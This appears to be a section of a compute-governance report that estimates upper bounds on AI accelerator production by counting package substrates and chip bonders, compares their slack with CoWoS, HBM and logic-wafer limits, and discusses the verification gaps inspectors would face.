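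Using four packages would reduce performance, because signals between them would have to cross the server board, which is slower and takes more power than crossing an interposer. That matters most for training large models, where processors exchange data constantly, and less for running smaller models that fit on one package. The industry is also moving toward larger substrates, which Counterpoint Research expects to exceed 100 × 100 millimetres and 40 layers, so a sudden interest in small packages with HBM would look odd.

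Designing new chips for this would probably take one to two years or more. But graphics cards already come close, because their memory is on the card instead of in the package, so the substrate holds only a processor. An agreement could cover small accelerators by counting every package that contains HBM, whatever its size, but it would need a separate rule for graphics cards, which have no HBM.

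### Which gap is most serious

The most serious gap at the end of 2026 is the output of Chinese plants that inspectors might not be able to enter. When fully equipped, Leading Technology's first Shenzhen plant alone could supply substrates for 4 to 6 million accelerators a year, far more than a small secret plant or a container of old substrates could. The count would miss this output even if nobody deceived the inspectors. False scrap reports could hide over a million pieces a year, but inspectors with access can defeat them by counting the pieces a plant starts. At plants they can't enter, inspectors would have to rely on records of Japanese film and glass sales, which will become less useful as Chinese suppliers improve.

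Direct mounting on the server board could become an even more serious gap, because it is the only one that doesn't require a party to refuse inspection or cheat. If Nvidia adopted CoWoP for ordinary commercial reasons, millions of declared accelerators would use no substrate, and the limit could be false. An agreement can prepare for this now by defining the counted part as whatever the interposer sits on, whether substrate or board.

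## Whether substrates or bonders give the tighter limit

An inspector could also limit accelerator output by counting bonders, the machines that place and join chips during packaging:

accelerators ≤ machines × hours × share of time in use × bonds per hour × yield ÷ bonds per accelerator

An outsider can't get a usable limit by counting either substrates or bonders. An inspector with access to the packaging lines will usually get a tighter limit from bonders, provided the machines can't run much faster than they appear to. Substrates are still useful because they also reveal packaging the inspector doesn't know about.

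### Which bonders to count and how fast they are

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes where the main version of CoWoS uses bonders. Flip-chip bonders place the chips face down on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts all the solder joints at once. Another bonding step later joins each interposer to its substrate.

The machines that place chips on the interposer are the best ones to count, because most ordinary processors have no interposer. A Blackwell needs ten placements, for two processor chips and eight memory stacks, and a Hopper needs seven. If the average in 2025 was eight, the estimated 10.9 million accelerators built that year took about 87 million placements.

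Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced* page gives a top speed of 7,000 chips an hour for one of the Dutch company's bonders. At that speed, one machine could place the chips for 700 Blackwells an hour, or 6.1 million a year if it never stopped. Two machines would be enough for all the accelerators built in 2025. Besi doesn't say whether TSMC uses this model, and packagers surely place large, expensive chips more slowly. But a strict upper bound has to use the top speed unless the inspector can show that the machine can't reach it on real products.

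Thermocompression bonders are much slower because they press and heat each chip individually. Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, gives 500 to 1,000 chips an hour for these machines and 3,000 to 10,000 for flip-chip bonders. The manufacturer Kulicke & Soffa reported in *High Productivity Thermo Compression Flip Chip Bonding* that its new machine could bond 1,000 to 2,000 chips an hour, compared with a few hundred for earlier ones. An inspector who relied on an old speed could estimate a limit several times too low.

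TSMC probably still used flip-chip bonders for nearly all of this work in 2025. ASMPT (2025), a Singapore equipment maker, said in mid-2025 that its thermocompression tools for placing chips on wafers were moving from pilot to volume production at "the leading foundry", evidently TSMC. In the first quarter of 2026, ASMPT took orders for only four more of these tools from a leading customer.

No public source gives the number of bonders that place chips on interposers. ASMPT has installed more than 500 thermocompression tools, but that figure covers all uses. Besi (2026) says its flip-chip systems gained share in AI-related packaging, but not how many it sold. Its revenue gives only a very rough upper limit on that number. Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports €166.4 million for the fourth quarter, 25.4 per cent more than in the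 third, so revenue for the two quarters was about €299 million. If Besi had sold only advanced flip-chip bonders, at Patel's price of about $450,000 each, that would be more than 700 machines.

Orders for tools used in the later step of joining the interposer to the substrate suggest that real speeds are far below the ratings. A packaging subcontractor ordered 19 of ASMPT's tools for this step in December 2025, and ASMPT received orders for more than 50 in July 2026. Each accelerator needs only one such bond, so at 500 an hour, three tools running non-stop could have handled the world's whole output in 2025. A packager would be unlikely to buy 19 machines, at over a million dollars each, if they worked that fast on large packages. Some of the machines may be for future growth or other products, but the difference between three tools and the number ordered is too large for that to be the only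 reason.

Bonders that stack memory chips limit the number of HBM stacks, which the inspector has to divide by the stacks per package to get the number of accelerators. Public data on bonders are better than on substrates. South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor had 90 per cent of the market for bonders used to make HBM3E, the generation Blackwell uses, according to a report relayed by TrendForce in April 2025. Digital Today (2026) gives Hanmi's 2025 revenue as 576.7 billion won. At roughly 3 billion won per machine, the price TrendForce relays for a 2026 order, Hanmi could have sold at most about 190 machines in 2025, though the limit would be higher if older models were cheaper.

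An eight-layer stack takes about eight bonds, so a Blackwell with eight stacks takes about 64. At 1,000 bonds an hour each, 190 machines could supply memory for 26 million Blackwells a year, or for twice as many accelerators with four stacks each. Hanmi has also begun to offer machines for joining chips on an interposer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time*. An inspector therefore has to update the list of bonder makers over time, like the list of substrate makers.

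### How substrates compare with other inputs

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the share of each input that the four American designers used in 2025. It multiplies the number of chips they made by the amount each chip needs, then divides by world supply (for CoWoS, TSMC's capacity). The designers used about 87 per cent of the CoWoS capacity, 90 per cent of the HBM by value and 10 per cent of the advanced logic wafers. If all the rest went to other products, the slack (supply divided by accelerator use) was about 1.15 for CoWoS, 1.1 for HBM and 10 for logic.

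The figures depend on assumptions about inventory and delays. Another Epoch AI calculation, which uses different ones, gives over 90 per cent for both CoWoS and HBM and about 12 per cent for logic. The 87 per cent refers to the capacity of whole packaging lines, in wafers per month, and neither calculation measures bonders. A limit based on the number of bonders could be equally tight only if placing chips were the slowest step on the line.

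Nobody seems to have published accelerators' share of ABF substrate capacity in 2025, but the earlier examples allow a rough estimate in panel-passes:

- PC substrates took about 6.2 million panel-passes, if plants made 200 million of them.
- Server processors took about 4.0 million. I-Connect007 reports a Gartner forecast of 14 million servers for 2026, 11.6 per cent more than in 2025, which implies 12.5 million in 2025. With one or two large processors each, they needed 13 to 25 million substrates, and the estimate uses 20 million.
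- Accelerators took about 2.7 million, if 3.3 million had Blackwell-size substrates and the other 7.8 million had substrates like Hopper's.

These add up to 12.9 million panel-passes, excluding games consoles, graphics cards, switches and other products. MarketPublishers' *Global ABF Substrate Market Growth 2025-2031* puts PCs at about 40 per cent of the ABF substrate market. If PCs also took that share of capacity, the total was about 15.5 million panel-passes and accelerators took 17 per cent.

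MarketPublishers' figure of 40 per cent is weak evidence, because it comes with no method and may be a share of revenue. If it is, PCs probably used more than 40 per cent of the capacity, since simple substrates earn less per panel-pass. The total would then be smaller and accelerators' share larger. A plausible range for their share is 12 to 25 per cent.

Accelerators' share is lower when measured by film. If the tenfold ratio from Counterpoint Research applies to Blackwell-size substrates, and a Hopper-size one uses about three times as much film as a PC chip, accelerators used as much film as 58 million PC chips. If PCs took 40 per cent of all film, accelerators took about 12 per cent.

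An inspector counting finished substrates can leave out those for PCs because they are below the size cutoff. Plants probably made about 34 million accelerator-class substrates in 2025: 11 million for accelerators, 20 million for server processors, and perhaps 3 million for switches and other large chips.

| Input counted | Accelerators' share in 2025 | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 90% | 1.1 |
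| TSMC's CoWoS capacity | 87% | 1.15 |
| Finished accelerator-class substrates | About 32% | About 3 |
| ABF substrate capacity, in panel-passes | About 17% | About 6 |
| ABF film, by area | About 12% | About 9 |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 10 |

So a substrate limit is much looser than one based on CoWoS or HBM, even if the substrates are counted perfectly. It is tighter than one based on logic wafers, but this could change soon. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect AI products to take just under 60 per cent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These shares include server processors and network chips for AI systems, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Even so, a slack of 10 for logic would clearly be out of date.

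The packaging limit is loosening. In a report that TrendForce relayed in August 2026, an executive said TSMC had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and was close to meeting demand. Idle lines would loosen it further, as they did for substrates in 2023.

When a limit is very tight, small errors can also push estimated use above it. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025. When it varied its assumptions in a simulation, a meaningful share of the results had the designers using more capacity than existed. For the whole year, the chance of this impossible result was close to zero for CoWoS and about 5 per cent for HBM.

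Stockpiles can make the HBM limit fail too. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. Huawei's 910B uses four stacks, so the shipment was enough for about 1.75 million 910Bs or about 875,000 910Cs. An inspector who counted only the HBM China received in 2025 would have missed the whole shipment.

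### The two limits with public data

The next three tables compare the limits for 2025, when the industry built about 10.9 million accelerators. In each table, one column lists the values that give the lowest defensible limit and another lists those that give the highest. Only the highest limit is a safe upper bound. The last column shows how much each factor changes the result.

| Limit | Factor | Lowest | Highest | Effect |
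|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | World revenue from suitable substrates | $7.4 billion | $14.75 billion | × 2 |
| | Price of one substrate | $200 | $24 | × 8.3 |
| | Addition for opening stock | 5% | 25% | × 1.2 |
| | Share that survives assembly | 95% | 100% | × 1.05 |
| | Result, million accelerators | 37 | 768 | × 21 |
| Bonders | Machines | 20 | 1,000 | × 50 |
| | Hours in the year | 8,760 | 8,760 | × 1 |
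| | Share of time in use | 50% | 100% | × 2 |
| | Bonds per hour | 500 | 7,000 | × 14 |
| | Yield | 95% | 100% | × 1.05 |
| | Bonds per accelerator | 10 | 7 | × 1.4 |
| | Result, million accelerators | 4.2 | 8,760 | × 2,100 |

The higher revenue figure covers all package substrates, because no source reports the large ones separately. The lower figure is based on the assumption that large substrates account for half of that revenue. The $24 is the earlier estimate for a Hopper-size substrate, using the highest average price on the Japanese chart. Twenty machines running nonstop at 500 chips an hour could have placed the 87 million chips in about a year. The figure of 1,000 machines is a guess, based on Besi's sales in half a year, which could have paid for more than 700.

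The substrate limit has a slack of 70, mostly because of the price. The bonder limit has a slack of about 800, because the number of machines and their speed are very uncertain. The lowest value of the bonder limit is less than half of the industry's true output, so it must be too low.

An outsider would get a much tighter limit from estimates of CoWoS capacity. The four designers built about 10 million accelerators in 2025. If they used 87 per cent of TSMC's capacity, TSMC could have packaged about 11.5 million of the same mix. This figure leaves out other packagers. DIGITIMES forecast in August 2024 that Amkor and ASE together would have capacity for 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, compared with over 65,000 at TSMC. Adding their capacity in that proportion raises the limit to about 14.5 million.

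Even this isn't a strict bound. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. Outside estimates of the number of wafers each designer used agree well only in some cases. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include Broadcom's other customers. And if packagers switched to smaller accelerators, more would fit on each wafer.

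### The two limits with inspected capacity

Now suppose inspectors can enter the plants, count the bonders and measure how fast they work, but can't see production records. Their count would be exact. Nobody has published the number of bonders, so the table uses an assumed 40, which would have been busy half the time in 2025 at 500 placements an hour. The bonder limit is proportional to this number.

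| Limit | Factor | Lowest | Highest | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | Suitable capacity, million panel-passes | 7 | 17 | × 2.4 |
| | Pieces started per panel-pass | 2.5 | 10.7 | × 4.3 |
| | Yield at the substrate plant | 71% | 100% | × 1.4 |
| | Addition for opening stock | 5% | 25% | × 1.2 |
| | Share that survives assembly | 95% | 100% | × 1.05 |
| | Result, million accelerators | 12 | 227 | × 18 |
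| Bonders | Machines | 40 | 40 | × 1 |
| | Hours in the year | 8,760 | 8,760 | × 1 |
| | Share of time in use | 70% | 95% | × 1.4 |
| | Bonds per hour | 500 | 1,000 | × 2 |
| | Yield | 95% | 100% | × 1.05 |
| | Bonds per accelerator | 10 | 7 | × 1.4 |
| | Result, million accelerators | 12 | 48 | × 4 |

The 7 million panel-passes cover lines that already make substrates for accelerators or server processors. The 17 million cover every ABF line, including some idle capacity. The lowest number of pieces would apply if the plants made only 80-millimetre substrates with ten passes each, and the highest if they made only Hopper-size substrates with six.

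The choice of product affects the substrate limit the most. An agreement that counted computing power instead of packages would reduce this uncertainty. A Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of a Hopper, so the lowest result equals about 31 million Hoppers and the highest 227 million. The highest is then about 7 times the lowest, instead of 18 times.

The bonder limit is nearly five times tighter than the substrate limit, but it depends on a speed that the operator controls. A packager could run its machines slowly during the inspection and faster afterwards. If the machines could place 7,000 chips an hour, the bonder limit would be 333 million, looser than the substrate limit.

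The inspector can deal with this by asking the machine's maker how fast it could place this particular chip with the required accuracy. Alternatively, the inspector can measure every step on the packaging line and use the slowest, because a fast bonder can't raise output if the ovens, moulding presses or testers can't keep up. This second method measures the line's capacity in wafers, as Epoch AI's estimates do, and makes the number of bonders almost irrelevant.

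### The two limits with records of each piece

Inspectors with full records can count how many substrates the plants made instead of estimating how many they could have made. The next table uses the estimate of 34 million accelerator-class substrates, of which 23 million went to processors, switches and other chips. Inspectors trace and subtract 95 per cent of those 23 million in the best case and 75 per cent in the worst.

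The bonder figures in the table are based on the assumption that 11 per cent of the packages on the lines were not accelerators, which roughly matches Epoch AI's CoWoS figure. Inspectors trace the same percentages of these non-accelerator packages.

| Limit | Factor | Lowest | Highest | Effect on result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | Finished pieces, million | 34.0 | 34.0 | None |
| | Drawn from stock, million | 0.5 | 1.5 | + 1.0 million |
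| | Traced to other chips, million | 21.9 | 17.3 | + 4.6 million |
| | Share that survives assembly | 97% | 100% | + 0.4 million |
| | Result, million accelerators | 12.2 | 18.2 | + 6.0 million |
| Bonders | Logged placements, million | 101 | 101 | None |
| | Placements per package, from the logs | 8 | 8 | None |
| | Packages traced to other chips, million | 1.3 | 1.1 | + 0.2 million |
| | Share that survives assembly | 97% | 100% | + 0.3 million |
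| | Result, million accelerators | 11.0 | 11.5 | + 0.5 million |

The bonder limit has a slack of less than 1.1, compared with about 1.7 for the substrate limit. Almost all of the difference comes from server processors, which rarely go through the bonders that place chips on interposers, so inspectors have few to subtract when calculating the bonder limit. If inspectors traced every processor and switch, the substrate limit would fall to about 12.5 million.

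These results assume honest, complete records. If a packager left one production line out of its logs, the bonder limit would fall below true output, and no one could detect the error from the logs.

### Which count is easier to evade

Bonders are easier for an inspector to track than substrates because they last for years and there are far fewer of them. An inspector can record each serial number, seal idle machines and install a counter on the rest. The makers know who bought each machine and often return to service it.

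Bonders are also small, quick to obtain and useful for other work. Besi's machine is 1.6 metres wide, 1.2 metres deep and 1.9 metres high, and weighs two tonnes. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* brochure gives a delivery time of eight to ten weeks for it. Patel reported in 2022 that Intel owned nearly 300 thermocompression tools, far more than its advanced packages needed, and used them on ordinary processors too. A company can therefore buy bonders for ordinary processors without attracting attention.

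One hidden bonder that placed 500 chips an hour and ran half the time could assemble 219,000 Blackwells a year. The operator would also need interposers, an oven and test equipment, but none of these requires a large building. The operator could assemble another 219,000 the following year without buying another bonder.

The cheat would need 219,000 new substrates each year. Making them would take about 124,000 panel-passes, a tenth of what the machines at the Shenzhen plant could process in early 2026, and would require new film and glass cloth every time. The alternative is to hide a stock of finished substrates, which is easy to store but runs out.

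An inspector counting substrates also doesn't need to know who does the packaging. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China, and that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are adopting Intel's EMIB to different degrees. An inspector who watched only TSMC's bonders would miss those accelerators, but each one still needs an ABF substrate. If packagers began to mount interposers directly on the server board, only a bonder count would include the resulting accelerators.

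### Errors the two limits share

The two limits are only partly independent, because some errors would make both of them too low.

| Error | Substrate limit | Bonder limit |
|---|---|---|
| Packages are smaller or simpler than assumed | Too low | Too low |
| Both calculations rely on the same estimate of total demand | Too low if demand was higher | Too low if demand was higher |
| The inspector overestimates assembly losses | Too low | Too low |
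| Someone hides a substrate plant, a stock or false scrap | Too low | Not affected |
| Interposers go directly onto the server board | Too low | Not affected |
| Someone hides a bonder or a packaging line | Not affected | Too low |
| Bonders run faster than the inspector believes | Not affected | Too low |

Package design affects the two limits by different amounts. If an inspector assumed that all accelerators were like Blackwell when they were really like Hopper, the capacity calculation would understate the number of substrates started by a factor of 4.3 and the bonder limit by a factor of 1.4. A large disagreement between the two would therefore be a clue that the inspector had assumed the wrong design.

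The examples here use Epoch AI's sales figures to estimate both how many substrates the industry used and how many placements its bonders made. If Epoch AI had missed two million accelerators, both estimates would be too low but would still agree with each other. To check one limit against the other, an inspector has to get substrate numbers from the substrate plants and placement numbers from the packagers.

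### Using both limits together

Bonders give the tighter limit. An inspector with only substrate records would have a limit of 18.2 million accelerators, and adding bonder records lowers it by 6.7 million, to 11.5 million.

The substrate limit doesn't lower the 11.5 million limit, but it matters if the packagers' records are incomplete. Suppose a hidden packaging line assembles 2 million accelerators on substrates from the declared plants, bringing total output to 12.9 million, above the bonder limit. The substrate limit still holds, so the inspector knows that output can't exceed 18.2 million even if none of the packaging logs can be trusted.

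Inspectors can sometimes get a lower total by comparing the limits separately for each type of accelerator. In this invented example, substrates are scarcer for large accelerators and bonders for small ones:

| Type | Substrate limit (million) | Bonder limit (million) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerators | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Small accelerators | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 15 | 13 |

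Comparing only the totals would give 15 million. Comparing each type separately works with records of finished pieces, because a large accelerator doesn't fit on a small substrate. It doesn't work with capacity, because a packager could use the same bonder for both types.

A gap between the two limits is normal, since many large substrates carry processors other than accelerators. Inspectors should look at the unexplained part of the gap. If plants made 34 million substrates, packagers mounted accelerators on 11.2 million, and inspectors traced 20.7 million to other chips, 2.1 million are left over. Most of those are probably in servers that the inspectors haven't traced. If the remainder grew to 4 million the next year while server sales and stocks stayed level, untraced servers would no longer be enough to explain it.

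Inspectors should then count the substrates in the packagers' and chip designers' warehouses, which is the quickest check. If the missing substrates aren't there, they should ask the buyers of server processors what they received. If the buyers can't account for the substrates either, the inspectors should look for an undeclared packaging line, starting with recent sales of bonders.

A gap in the other direction is more alarming. If packagers logged 12 million finished accelerators but the substrate plants and known stocks could have supplied only 11 million, then at least a million accelerators either used uncounted substrates or were built without one. Before looking for a secret substrate plant, inspectors should check that both counts cover the same period and that each accelerator has one substrate.
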